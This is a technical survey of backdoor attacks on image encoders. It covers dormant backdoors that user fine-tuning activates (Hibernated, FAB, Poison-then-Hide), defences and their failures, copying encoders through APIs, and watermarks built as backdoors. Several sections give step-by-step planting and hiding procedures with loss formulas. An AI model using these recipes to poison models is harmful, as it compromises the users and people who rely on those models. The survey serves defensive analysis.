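Yao and colleagues planted their backdoor at the fourteenth layer of a 16-layer face-recognition network. It kept working when the user trained only later layers, but its success rate dropped to 0% once the user trained any layer before the fourteenth. The user's pictures don't contain the trigger, so training doesn't preserve the trigger's effect on that layer's features, and changes to the earlier layers disrupt it.

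Fine-tuning removes other backdoors less completely. In *Hibernated Backdoor*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models that they had attacked with BadNets and two other older methods. The attacks still succeeded 43% to 63% of the time after training only the final layers, and 19% to 23% of the time after training every layer. An untampered model in their preliminary tests scored 0.18% on the same measure, so the backdoors were much weaker but still present.

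A backdoor can survive fine-tuning by using neurons that clean pictures don't activate. In many networks, a neuron that outputs zero for every clean picture gets no correction from those pictures, so training on them barely changes its weights. This may partly explain why BadEncoder survived full fine-tuning on the pets dataset, though nobody has checked.

Full fine-tuning also needs more data. When Yao and colleagues trained more layers on the same pictures, the classifier began to overfit and its accuracy fell. They suggest that users run the attack on their own copy of the model to find the earliest layer where it works, then include that layer in the training. However, an attacker with more data and computing power might reach an earlier layer. BadEncoder also changes the whole encoder, so users have no single layer to look for.

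### Backdoors that fine-tuning activates

Ning and colleagues designed the Hibernated Backdoor so that the user's clean training would do the attacker's work. Let L_m be the attacker's loss, which is low when marked pictures get the target label, and let g_m be its gradient, the direction in which it rises fastest. If g_c is the gradient for the user's clean pictures and η is the size of a training step, then

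$$L_m(\theta - \eta g_c) \approx L_m(\theta) - \eta\,(g_m \cdot g_c)$$

where θ stands for the model's weights. Suppose g_c is (3, 1), g_m is (2, 1) and η is 0.1. The dot product is 7, so a clean training step also lowers the attacker's loss by about 0.7. If g_m were (−1, 3), the dot product would be 0 and the step would barely affect the backdoor.

The attack increases the mutual information between the two gradients. This does not guarantee a positive dot product, but it seems to work in practice. The attacker repeats three steps:

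1. Train the model on ordinary pictures.
2. Adjust it to increase the mutual information between clean and malicious gradients.
3. Train it on marked pictures with their correct labels, which hides the backdoor.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack's success rate rose from 0.16% to about 98% after a few steps of fine-tuning on 100 clean images. None of seven detectors flagged the models while the backdoor was inactive.

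An attacker can also simulate the user's fine-tuning. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models, called FAB, that does this. At each step, the attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on a general dataset for 50 steps, measures how strongly the copy shows the unwanted behaviour, and uses the result to adjust the original. A second loss term measures the behaviour after random noise is added to the weights, so that the behaviour doesn't depend on one particular kind of fine-tuning. A third keeps the released model close to a harmless one.

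FAB needs no trigger in the input, because fine-tuning activates the behaviour. One attacked model included a planted advertising phrase in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset. After fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the rate was only 0.6%, so fine-tuning does not reliably activate the behaviour.

### How Poison-then-Hide works

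Poison-then-Hide applies simulated fine-tuning to image encoders and returns to using a trigger. In the main example, the attacker starts with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and expects the user to adapt it to RESISC, a collection of satellite and aerial pictures in 45 classes. The target class is "parking lot". The attacker has access to labelled pictures from RESISC, but not the ones the user will train on.

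In the first stage, the attacker fine-tunes ten copies of the clean encoder on these pictures. The attacker then looks for a faint pattern δ that has little effect on the original model but makes the copies output "parking lot":

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\log\big(1-p_0(t \mid x+\delta)\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(t \mid x+\delta)$$

Here K is the number of copies, and p₀ and p_k are the probabilities that the original model and copy k assign to target class t. The attacker averages this loss over many pictures x. Each pixel value may change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In tests on house numbers, a pattern optimized on one copy was unreliable, but one optimized on five copies worked nearly as well as one optimized on ten.

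In the second stage, the attacker trains the encoder on the real task and the backdoor together, adding the trigger and the false label to 5% of the RESISC pictures. Two more loss terms preserve the model's performance on ImageNet and keep its weights close to their original values.

The third stage hides the backdoor. The attacker continues training on the real task but replaces the backdoor term with

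$$\max\big(0,\; 2 + z_t - \max_{k \neq t} z_k\big)$$

where z_k is the model's score for class k on a marked picture. If "parking lot" scores 6 and the highest other class scores 5, the penalty is 3. It falls to zero once "parking lot" is at least two points behind another class.

The attacker then releases the encoder as an ordinary ImageNet model. The whole process takes 30 minutes to six hours on one graphics card.

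| Stage | RESISC accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After planting | 92.21 | 99.51 |
| At release | 2.09 | 0.01 |
| After the user's clean fine-tuning | 92.87 | 87.05 |

The 0.01% success rate is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. At release, the model classified RESISC pictures no better than random guessing, presumably because its output layer was no longer trained for that task. It could hardly have produced "parking lot" reliably even if the encoder's response to the trigger were intact. A better test would be to train a new RESISC classifier on the frozen released encoder and then add the trigger, but Jin and colleagues report no such test.

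It is also unclear how much fine-tuning "activates" the backdoor. In a test on house numbers, Jin and colleagues set the weight of the hiding term to zero, and the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 52.35%, compared with 59.21% with the term at its usual weight. The backdoor therefore survived fine-tuning whether or not the attacker tried to hide it. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the suppression faster than it weakens the backdoor, although their theory does not establish how this happens.

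The optimized trigger seems essential for the backdoor to survive fine-tuning. Random noise, a wave pattern and the latent backdoor's trigger could also work well after planting, but fine-tuning largely erased their effects. Training the model on the real task also appears to help. Among versions saved at different points during planting, those with higher accuracy on RESISC tended to have higher attack success rates after fine-tuning (correlation 0.54). Jin and colleagues call this training necessary, but that correlation leaves most of the variation in success rates unexplained.

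### Comparison with earlier dormant backdoors

Jin and colleagues compared success rates, in percent, after full fine-tuning. For Camelyon17, which contains tissue images, the target class is "no tumor".

| Encoder and task | Poison-then-Hide | FAB | Hibernated | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | 54.10 | 52.33 | 53.81 | not listed |
| ResNet-50, RESISC | 87.05 | 22.40 | 12.30 | 2.26 |
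| CLIP, RESISC | 60.41 | 2.01 | 2.10 | 1.88 |
| ResNet-50, Camelyon17 | 97.78 | 97.42 | 97.33 | 50.66 |
| CLIP, Camelyon17 | 73.30 | 59.88 | 53.10 | 49.39 |

Poison-then-Hide is far ahead on RESISC, but its lead over FAB and Hibernated is too small to matter on house numbers, and on Camelyon17 with ResNet-50.

The comparison may also underrate FAB, which Jin and colleagues had to adapt from language models. In the original language-model experiments, the unwanted behaviour hardly appeared before fine-tuning. The image version's success rate on RESISC fell from 97.25% before fine-tuning to 22.40% after it, whereas a dormant backdoor's should rise. Hibernated reached 90% to 99% in its developers' own tests, but those used ten-class tasks and user images that resembled the attacker's.

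### The stricter flip rate

The ordinary success rate can be especially misleading when there are only two classes, because it includes pictures that already show the target class. Suppose a test set has 500 pictures with tumors and 500 without, and the classifier gets them all right. A trigger that does nothing still has a success rate of 50% for "no tumor". One that switches 300 of the tumor pictures to "no tumor" has a success rate of 80%.

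Jin and colleagues therefore also report a flip rate:

$$\frac{\text{pictures from other classes that the trigger switches to the target}}{\text{all pictures from other classes}}$$

A picture counts in the numerator only if the classifier did not give it the target label before the trigger was added. In the example, the useless trigger has a flip rate of 0% and the other has 60%.

The Camelyon17 results are less alarming when measured by flip rate. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 models on images from three hospitals and tested them on images from a fourth. Poison-then-Hide had an ordinary success rate of 91.94% but a flip rate of 71.81%. Hibernated's flip rate was 63.26%, but results varied so much between runs that the two attacks may be about equally effective.

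On RESISC, the two measures should differ much less, because only about one picture in 45 shows a parking lot.

### What the attacker has to foresee

An attacker using Poison-then-Hide must predict the kind of task and one of its classes, but the exact dataset matters less. When the attacker used RESISC and the user fine-tuned on UC Merced, another aerial image dataset with a "parking lot" class, the flip rate was 87.46% on ResNet-50, 48.91% on CLIP and 39.74% on DINOv2.

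The attack fails when the change in the images is larger. Jin and colleagues planted a backdoor for house numbers with "2" as the target, but it did not work on MNIST, which contains the same ten digits, handwritten.

| User fine-tunes on | Test pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Ordinary success rate (%) | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | House numbers | 97.37 | 54.10 | 45.22 |
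| House numbers | MNIST | 89.18 | 11.55 | 1.07 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 99.39 | 10.37 | 0.04 |

The ordinary success rate of about 10% in the last row comes almost entirely from pictures that really show a "2".

The attacker doesn't need much data. With 3,000 labelled images of house numbers, the attack succeeded 55.29% of the time, even though the user trained on about 200 times as many images.

The attack can weaken when the user's training data overlaps with the attacker's. In one RESISC experiment, the success rate was 0% when the user's data included correctly labelled copies of all the pictures the attacker had marked. When it included a quarter of them, the results varied too widely between runs for the average to be informative. An attacker who takes pictures from a public dataset could therefore lose the backdoor if the user trains on the same dataset. Users can't rely on this, though,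 because in the first row of the table the user's house-number pictures included the attacker's training pictures, and the backdoor still worked.

### Four ways to repair an encoder

*Fine-pruning* removes the neurons that are least active on clean pictures, then fine-tunes the model to recover its accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to leave these neurons unchanged. In Ning and colleagues' tests, pruning 60% of the neurons cut the success rates of three older backdoors to between 7% and 11% and left accuracy at about 93%. The Hibernated Backdoor still succeeded 90.61% of the time, apparently because it uses the neurons needed for clean pictures.

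Yao and colleagues found that pruning reduced the latent backdoor's success rate only after they had removed a quarter of the neurons, and accuracy eventually fell below 11.5%. In *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that existing pruning methods often fail to find the weights responsible for a backdoor. They propose a new pruning method and argue that the approach remains useful when the user has little clean data.

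*Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (2024) describes MIMIC, a method that trains a new encoder to replace the suspect one. The new encoder starts with random weights, so it inherits nothing directly. MIMIC uses mutual information to estimate which layers of the suspect encoder hold useful knowledge, then trains the new encoder to imitate those layers. It needed less than 5% of the clean data and outperformed seven other repair methods on two attacks.

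*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* presents MARTINI as a repair for both fixed triggers and triggers that vary from image to image. The method tries to reconstruct images that contain the trigger and retrains the model to give them their correct labels.

*Mudjacking* (2024) repairs an encoder after someone notices it making a mistake in use. Its loss has three terms. One keeps the encoder's output for ordinary pictures close to what it was before the repair. The other two presumably correct the reported picture and extend the correction to other pictures with the same trigger. The tests covered five existing attacks and thirteen designed to evade the repair. The method can also fix mistakes not caused by a backdoor, so the user doesn't have to establish the cause first. However, it can't remove a backdoor until an attack has succeeded at least once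 and someone has noticed.

### How the defences did against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against their own attack, but not Mudjacking. Neural Cleanse and DECREE, which search for triggers, flagged none of the five released models. DECREE also missed all five fine-tuned models. Neural Cleanse flagged one of them, but "parking lot" was not among its five most suspicious classes, so the alarm may have been a coincidence.

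DeDe, which compares each picture with a reconstruction from its embedding, was no more useful. It rejected 79% of clean pictures on ResNet-50 and 89% on CLIP. The trigger still worked on 95.56% of the marked pictures that DeDe let through on ResNet-50, and on 65.95% on CLIP.

The table shows the results of Jin and colleagues' attempts to repair models, all with RESISC as the task. Without a repair, the attack's success rate after fine-tuning was 87.05% on ResNet-50 and 60.41% on CLIP.

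| Repair | Accuracy after repair (%) | Success rate after repair (%) | Success rate after more clean training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning of the released model | 3.15 | 0.16 | 60.46 |
| Fine-pruning of the fine-tuned model | 61.69 | 20.13 | 47.63 |
| MIMIC on the released model, clean reference | not listed | 0.33 | 19.93 |
| MIMIC on the released model, pruned reference | not listed | 3.80 | 47.49 |
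| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, clean reference | not listed | 0.33 | 6.70 |
| MIMIC on the fine-tuned model, pruned reference | not listed | 2.89 | 25.06 |
| MARTINI | 61.97 | 99.85 | 81.50 |
| CLIP-Inspector's repair, on CLIP | 95.07 | 2.15 | not listed |

Pruning the fine-tuned model weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Further training to recover the accuracy lost in pruning brought accuracy back to 92.38%, but also raised the attack's success rate from 20% to 48%.

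MIMIC's low rates immediately after repair are hard to interpret. A working classifier should label about 2% of marked pictures "parking lot" because they actually show one. A rate of 0.33% suggests that the classifier no longer recognised parking lots, but this can't be confirmed without accuracy figures. The rates after further training are more informative, and the best of them, 6.70%, is close to what an untampered model would give.

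Jin and colleagues also used MIMIC differently from its developers, so their results are a poor guide to how well the original method works. They gave the repaired network a clean or pruned encoder to imitate, and the repaired network apparently started from the suspect encoder's weights. If it had started from random weights and learned from a clean encoder, there would have been no backdoor to return.

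Whichever model Jin and colleagues repaired with MARTINI, the repair lowered accuracy by 30 points and left the backdoor intact. They describe applying it to a fine-tuned model, but the accuracy and attack success rate listed before the repair, 92.21% and 99.51%, match those of the model just after the backdoor was planted.

CLIP-Inspector did much better. It flagged all five CLIP models, and its repair, which uses the trigger pattern it recovers, cut the attack success rate to 2.15%, about what an untampered classifier would give, with almost no change in accuracy. Jin and colleagues had to adapt the tool to models without trained prompts, and Jindal and colleagues have not tested it on triggers that are meaningful objects or features.

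The CLIP-Inspector test included no clean CLIP models, so it doesn't show how often the adapted tool raises a false alarm. Jin and colleagues also don't report a success rate after further clean training, the step that brought the backdoor back after pruning and MIMIC.

A user could also try to disrupt the trigger by degrading every picture before the encoder processes it. On the UC Merced dataset, random noise cut Poison-then-Hide's success rate from 93.88% to 36.27% but also lowered accuracy from 89.50% to 74.13%. Yao and colleagues similarly found that blurring brought the latent backdoor's success rate below 20% only when accuracy fell below 65%.

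### Test after the last training step

Fine-tuning can erase one backdoor and activate another, so a test of the downloaded encoder is weak evidence about the final model. A repair can also look successful until the next round of training. The user should therefore test the model after all training is finished, including any LoRA training or repair. A model trained on new data every month needs to be retested each time.

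The rule also applies when a company adapts an encoder and its customers retrain the product. For this situation, Ning and colleagues built a version of the Hibernated Backdoor that responds only to training data like a particular customer's. In their test, the customer's digits had white borders. Fine-tuning on ordinary digits left the backdoor's success rate at 0.44%, while fine-tuning on digits with the border raised it to 99.84%. When 40% of the training pictures had the border, the success rate was still below 5% and the detectors did not find the backdoor.

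A company that fine-tunes the model itself and then tests it would miss this backdoor. Whoever trains the model last has to test it, or send it back to someone who can. Testing may be difficult for customers who train the model on a phone or camera, since they often lack the computing power and expertise.

Even a well-timed test can miss a backdoor. Neural Cleanse and DECREE failed to detect Poison-then-Hide even after fine-tuning. CLIP-Inspector is the best-supported detector for CLIP models. For other encoders, none of the detectors that Jin and colleagues tested was reliable, so a clean scan is only weak evidence that the encoder is safe.

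The useful figures for judging a claimed repair are the backdoor's success rate after further clean training and the accuracy at that point.

### Repair or replace

If a trustworthy encoder of similar quality is available, replacing the suspect one is usually better than repairing it. Replacement requires training the classifier again, but a repair may take almost as much work. Models needed more training after both pruning and MARTINI, and the version of MIMIC that worked best against Poison-then-Hide needed a clean encoder, which the user could generally use directly instead.

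If a republisher is suspected of adding the backdoor, the user should start again from the original developer's release. Comparing that release with the fine-tuned model would reveal little, because the attacker's changes are no longer easy to separate from the user's own.

Replacing an encoder disrupts a search index or vision-language model that depends on its exact embeddings, but many repairs would too, because full fine-tuning and pruning followed by more training both change the embeddings. Mudjacking is the most suitable of these methods because its loss explicitly preserves the embeddings of ordinary images. The user would still need to measure how far the embeddings moved and check that search results or descriptions remain accurate.

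If a specialist encoder has no trustworthy equivalent, the user could try MIMIC as its developers intended, with a new network that starts from random weights, or use CLIP-Inspector if the encoder is a version of CLIP. Either way, it would be sensible to keep screening incoming images and to avoid using the model for decisions where one wrong label could do serious harm.

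## Using a backdoor to prove ownership of an encoder

A company that trains an encoder may find a competitor selling a product that behaves much like it. The competitor may have got the weights from an employee or a hacked server, or may have trained a copy on embeddings bought from the company's service. The company usually sees only the output of the competitor's product, so it cannot compare the weights.

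A watermark is a hidden property that an owner puts in a model to prove later where it came from. Most watermarks for encoders are backdoors. The owner trains the encoder to respond unusually to a secret trigger, then checks whether a suspect product responds the same way.

### Copying an encoder through its API

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *StolenEncoder*, showed that a customer of an embedding service can copy the encoder without seeing its weights. The attacker collects unlabelled pictures, buys one embedding for each, and trains a new encoder to reproduce them. With f_t as the target encoder, f_s as the copy, d as a distance and A(x) as a randomly altered version of picture x, the loss is

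$$L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_s(x), f_t(x)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} d\big(f_s(A(x)), f_t(x)\big)$$

The second term gives the attacker extra training examples. A contrastive encoder gives altered versions of a picture nearly the same embedding, so the attacker can reuse f_t(x) for A(x) instead of paying for a second embedding.

OpenAI trained CLIP for 432 hours on 592 graphics cards. Liu and colleagues copied its image encoder in 53.9 hours on one card, using 113,000 pictures. On four tasks, classifiers built on the copy were at least 93% as accurate as those built on the original. Copying an encoder from Clarifai, a company that sells embeddings, cost them $16.

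A copied encoder can match the original much more closely on some tasks than on others. In *SSLGuard*, Cong, He and Zhang (2022) used 50,000 unlabelled STL-10 pictures to copy an ImageNet encoder for about $64. Training the original cost about $5,700 in computing. The copy's accuracy was 94.6% on STL-10, compared with 94.8% for the original, and 76.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.5%.

Services have no good way to stop this copying. Liu and colleagues found that rounding the embeddings did not hurt the copy. Two stronger distortions hurt the copy but also made the embeddings worse for honest customers.

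### How an ownership test works

A test based on a backdoor has four steps:

1. The owner chooses a secret trigger and trains the encoder to respond to it, while keeping the embeddings of ordinary pictures in place, much as BadEncoder's attacker does.
2. The owner releases the encoder or sells access to it.
3. On finding a suspect product, the owner sends it pictures with and without the trigger.
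4. The owner calculates how likely the responses would be if the product had no connection with the encoder.

Suppose the suspect product is a classifier with ten classes. The owner sends 20 varied pictures with the trigger, and 10 of them get the label "truck". If an unrelated classifier would give each picture that label 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability of 10 or more is

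$$\sum_{k=10}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.1^k\,0.9^{20-k} \approx 0.000007$$

or about 7 in a million. That looks like strong evidence, but it depends entirely on the 10%.

| Chance of the label on an unrelated classifier | Probability of at least 10 in 20 | Pictures out of 20 needed to get below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 in a million | 10 |
| 15% | 2.5 in 10,000 | 12 |
| 37.5% | 18% | 18 |

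The last row is realistic because it matches the baseline for "one" in Jia and colleagues' house-number tests. An owner who assumed a 10% baseline could accuse an innocent company on evidence that would turn up by chance about one time in six.

The owner can estimate the true rate by adding a different pattern of the same size to the same pictures and sending them to the suspect classifier and to unrelated classifiers for the same task.

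The calculation also assumes that the owner predicted "truck" beforehand. If the owner would have accepted any of the ten labels as proof, the probability could be up to ten times higher, or about 7 in 100,000. An owner who checked 10,000 unrelated products this way could expect to make up to 0.7 false accusations.

### Watermarks that need embeddings

SSLGuard, Cong and colleagues' watermark, has a secret key with three parts: a set of pictures containing the trigger, a vector of 256 random numbers, and a small network called a decoder. The owner trains the encoder and decoder so that the decoder turns the embeddings of the triggered pictures into vectors close to the secret one. A picture passes if the cosine similarity between its decoded vector and the secret vector is above 0.5, and the owner claims ownership of the encoder if more than half the pictures pass.

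Two random directions in 256 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.06 of zero, so they would almost never reach 0.5 by luck, but a decoder's outputs are not random directions, and similar pictures could produce the same accidental match. The tests on other encoders are better evidence, because no pictures passed on three clean encoders or on encoders watermarked with a different key, though the sample is small.

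An ordinary watermark may disappear when someone trains a copy of the encoder on its embeddings. To prevent this, an owner using SSLGuard trains a "shadow" encoder to imitate the watermarked one, and adjusts the trigger and decoder until the key works on both. This step raised the share of pictures that passed on stolen copies from 0% to 90–100%.

*Watermarking Vision-Language Pre-trained Models for Multi-modal Embedding as a Service* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents VLPMarker, which watermarks CLIP's embeddings without changing its weights. The service multiplies each image or text embedding by a secret matrix W before sending it to the customer. W is close to a rotation, so it nearly preserves the angles between embeddings, and search and zero-shot classification work almost as before. The owner also trains W to bring the embeddings of 1,024 mismatched image-caption pairs closer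 together.

The owner can then run two tests on a suspect service. The first checks whether the mismatched pairs are closer together in the suspect's embeddings than in CLIP's original embeddings. The second reverses W on the suspect's embeddings and checks whether this recovers the originals.

The evidence for the first test is doubtful. An exact rotation cannot bring any pair closer together, so the signal has to come from the small ways in which W differs from a rotation. Tang and colleagues report that, on a copied service, the pairs' cosine similarity was 0.116 higher and their squared distance 0.0072 lower. By their definition, squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a 0.116 rise in similarity should have lowered the squared distance by 0.232. At least one of the reported figures must be wrong or measure something else.

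The second test looks stronger, with an average similarity of 99.81% on the copied service. However, Tang and colleagues report no result for an independently trained encoder, so the risk of a false accusation is unknown. A thief can also defeat this test by reordering the numbers in every embedding, which leaves the owner with only the first test. If CLIP's weights leak, the thief can leave out W.

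VLPMarker has the unusual advantage that the service can use a different matrix for each customer. In a simulation with 1,024 customers, Tang and colleagues identified the right customer every time.

Two newer methods put the mark inside the encoder. *ActiveMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2025) retrains a few layers together with a small network that hides a message in the encoder's internal representation of selected pictures. Chistyakova and Pautov report that the message remains detectable after fine-tuning. *RandMark* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) uses random watermarks, and they claim a low rate of false detections. Both methods presumably require access to the internal representation, which a competitor's finished product rarely provides.

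### Watermarks that need only the product's answers

If the suspect has built a classifier on the stolen encoder, the owner may see only labels and doesn't know in advance what those labels will be. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Watermarking Pre-trained Encoders in Contrastive Learning*, therefore train the encoder to make triggered pictures go wrong in any direction. With f as the clean encoder, f′ as the watermarked one and x ⊕ e as a picture with the trigger, the loss is

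$$L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f(x), f'(x \oplus e)\big) - \frac{\eta}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} s\big(f(x), f'(x)\big)$$

where s is cosine similarity. The first term pushes triggered pictures away from their original embeddings, and the second keeps ordinary pictures in place. The owner counts how often adding the trigger changes a label.

| Encoder | Task | Labels changed, clean encoder (%) | Labels changed, watermarked encoder (%) |
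|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | STL10 | 22.09 | 91.76 |
| SimCLR | GTSRB | 37.43 | 93.37 |
| SimCLR | SVHN | 54.94 | 80.13 |
| MoCo v2 | STL10 | 7.01 | 90.51 |
| MoCo v2 | GTSRB | 12.47 | 93.92 |
| MoCo v2 | SVHN | 4.52 | 84.37 |

The watermarked encoders always score higher than the baseline, but the baseline itself varies twelvefold. A rule that flagged any classifier whose labels changed more than half the time would have wrongly flagged a classifier of house numbers.

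*SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the encoder to give all triggered pictures similar embeddings. A classifier will then tend to give them all the same label, whatever the task. To help the watermark carry over to unfamiliar tasks, Lv and colleagues train it on 8,000 pictures from several datasets, leaving out the one they test on.

The owner measures how varied the labels are with Shannon entropy:

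$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \log_2 y_i$$

where yᵢ is the share of pictures that get label i, out of M labels. (The published formula omits the minus sign.) If ten labels are equally common, H is 3.32. If one label takes 85% of the pictures and the other nine share the rest equally, H is 1.09.

The owner calculates the entropy H for several groups of ordinary pictures and one group of triggered pictures, then checks whether H is unusually low for the triggered group. The check uses Neural Cleanse's anomaly score with a sign added, so that the score is positive only when H is below the median. The owner claims the encoder if the score is above 3. For example, if the median is 3.30 and the median absolute deviation is 0.02, an H of 1.09 scores about 75.

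Lv and colleagues say that a score above 3 means at least a 99.7% probability that the model contains the watermark. But even if the scores follow a bell curve, 99.7% is how often a model without the watermark would stay within the limits, not how often an accusation would be right.

Lv and colleagues' highest score for a clean model was 1.22, but *ArmSSL* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports values of up to 4.53. Jiang, Gao and colleagues may have ignored the sign, since Lv and colleagues' clean models scored as low as −3.92. If they kept the sign, the threshold of 3 would produce false accusations.

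Jiang and colleagues' watermark, ArmSSL, compares pairs of pictures. The owner picks one cluster of similar pictures and adds the trigger to copies of them. Training makes each copy's embedding perpendicular to the original's and spreads the copies among the other clusters so that they don't form a suspicious cluster of their own. Training also reduces the sliced Wasserstein distance between triggered and ordinary embeddings, as the DRUPE attack does to avoid detection.

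If the suspect offers embeddings, the owner compares them directly. If it offers a classifier, the owner needs its confidence in each class and tests whether the trigger changes those values by more than a set margin, which was 0.15 in some of the experiments. The p-values (the probability of a result at least this strong without the watermark) were close to 1 for classifiers built on clean encoders, while those listed for watermarked encoders were all 10⁻¹⁶ or lower.

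### How well the watermarks survive

The table shows the results from each method's developers.

| Watermark | Output the owner needs | Effect on accuracy | After fine-tuning every layer | After pruning | On a copy trained from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSLGuard | Embeddings | For example, 1.1 points lower on CIFAR-10 with MoCo v2 | Still detectable, but in an easy test | Usually close to 100% of pictures pass; 50% in the worst case | 90% to 100% of pictures pass |
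| Wu and colleagues | Labels | Up to 2.1 points lower | 82% to 87% of labels change | 88% change with 60% of weights removed, 60% with 80% removed | Not tested |
| SSL-WM | Labels | Up to 5.7 points lower on images | Scores of 21.5 to 480.5 | Detectable until accuracy collapses | Not tested |
| VLPMarker | Embeddings | Up to 0.2 points lower | Not tested | Not tested | Detectable, with the doubts above |
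| ArmSSL | Embeddings or confidence values | Up to 3.2 points lower | Detectable, according to Jiang and colleagues | Detectable, according to Jiang and colleagues | No figure |

Lv and colleagues report that SSL-WM lowers accuracy by only 0.41 points on average, but that average includes large gains for one type of encoder. For another type, accuracy on traffic signs fell from 95.75% to 90.05%.

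SSLGuard's fine-tuning test was easy because Cong and colleagues trained the pruned encoder to imitate the watermarked one. This restored the watermark as well as the accuracy. Fine-tuning on a new task would be a harder test. The worst pruning result also fails their own rule, which requires more than half of the pictures to pass. However, no pictures passed on clean encoders, so a lower threshold seems safe.

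The fine-tuned results for Wu and colleagues' method lack a baseline. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on SVHN from about 67% to 94%, and it probably also affected how easily a white square could change the label a clean model predicts.

The choice of watermark therefore depends on which theft the owner fears. SSLGuard is the best supported against someone who copies an embedding service, while SSL-WM is better suited to leaked weights that end up inside a classifier. SSLGuard's own test cannot run on labels, and when Lv and colleagues tried their label test on SSLGuard encoders, it failed on three of four tasks. That comparison may be a little unfair, because they used a trigger covering 1.56% of the picture, much smaller than SSLGuard's usual 35%.

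### False claims and forged marks

An ownership test can falsely implicate a company even when the p-value is tiny. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which the owner of a public dataset adds a faint trigger to some of its pictures, then later tests whether a suspect encoder gives triggered pictures unusually similar embeddings. The p-value was about 10⁻³¹⁷ for an encoder trained on the dataset, and about 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴⁹ for three encoders trained on other data.

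Any ordinary significance test would have wrongly flagged all three innocent encoders as copies. The trigger probably makes any encoder's outputs for different pictures slightly more similar, and a test with enough pictures will detect even a slight effect. A suspect encoder's response to the trigger should be compared with unrelated encoders' responses to the same trigger, not with its own response to ordinary pictures.

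Someone may also forge a watermark. Lv and colleagues searched for an adversarial patch on an encoder that carried Wu and colleagues' watermark, and found one that changed 92.32% of labels, compared with 89.01% for the real trigger. A thief could present such a patch as a watermark and claim to own the encoder. The patch would probably work on the owner's original encoder too, so comparing the two encoders wouldn't settle the dispute.

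A defence is to generate the trigger from a hash of the owner's name and a secret key. A thief who finds a working patch cannot work backwards to a name and key that produce it. However, a thief could try thousands of keys and keep the pattern that works best, which is a concern when random patterns already change many labels. The owner should therefore deposit a dated record of the hash before releasing the encoder, and a court should ignore any trigger without such a record.

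A thief can also add a second watermark to the stolen encoder. When Cong and colleagues did this with SSLGuard, at least 98% of pictures passed with the new key and 100% with the original one, so a test of the stolen encoder supports both claims. Lv and colleagues suggest comparing the versions each side can produce, because the real owner has an encoder with only the original watermark, while the thief's version has both. This works as long as the thief cannot remove the original watermark.

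### When a security check finds the watermark

An owner who uses a backdoor to prove ownership wants it to stay hidden and survive retraining, but a user checking for backdoors wants to find and remove it. The encoder's weights look much the same whether the backdoor was planted to prove ownership or to attack users.

Jiang and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of triggered pictures on encoders watermarked with SSLGuard and SSL-WM. DECREE, a detector that looks for this kind of similarity, flagged both and recovered patterns very similar to the real triggers. Another detector, MMBD, also flagged a classifier built on an SSL-WM encoder.

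Lv and colleagues describe SSL-WM as stealthy, partly because Neural Cleanse did not recover the right trigger. But Neural Cleanse did flag suspicious classes in three of the four classifiers. A careful buyer who saw that result would have reason to worry, and a thief would know that the encoder needs cleaning.

Because these watermarks are themselves backdoors, better backdoor detectors also weaken the watermarks of honest owners. Techniques for hiding watermarks are also useful to attackers. For example, ArmSSL combines a secret trigger with training that protects the watermark against the detectors DECREE and MMBD, and an attacker could adapt the same training to hide a harmful response.

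Repair creates a similar conflict, because a user who repairs a properly licensed encoder as a security precaution may erase its watermark by accident. MIMIC, which trains a replacement network from random weights, seems the repair method most likely to do this, but none of the watermark papers discussed here reports testing it. A licence that forbids removing the watermark may therefore also forbid repairs that a cautious user would want to make.

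### What a user can ask about a declared watermark

A supplier whose encoder fails a scan might say that the scanner found a watermark. This could be true, but a scan cannot reveal intent, so it is more useful to check what the trigger does in the user's own application.

The supplier could reveal the trigger to the user or, to limit the risk of a leak, to an independent auditor. The auditor can add it to pictures from the application, count how often the label changes, and check whether one label dominates. If the pattern recovered by the scanner has an effect that the declared trigger doesn't, the supplier still has to explain that pattern. Even if the declared trigger is harmless, the encoder could contain a second backdoor.

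Some watermark triggers are dangerous if they leak. With SSL-WM, Jiang and colleagues found that in every task they tried, more than 85% of triggered pictures got the same label. Anyone who learned the trigger could submit one triggered picture, see the label, and then use the trigger as an ordinary backdoor. The attacker could not choose the label, but almost any fixed answer could be harmful in a traffic-sign reader. Wu and colleagues' trigger causes errors without favouring a label. The ArmSSL trigger is also meant to avoid a dominant label, although it must still change the classifier's output for the owner's test to work.

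The ownership test can leak the trigger, because the owner has to send triggered pictures to the suspect. Lv and colleagues recommend mixing them with many ordinary pictures and using several accounts, but a suspect who keeps records could still search them after being accused. A trigger revealed in court is no longer secret, and by then many honest customers may be using the same encoder. An owner could reduce this problem by planting several triggers and using a different one for each dispute, though each extra trigger is another possible backdoor.

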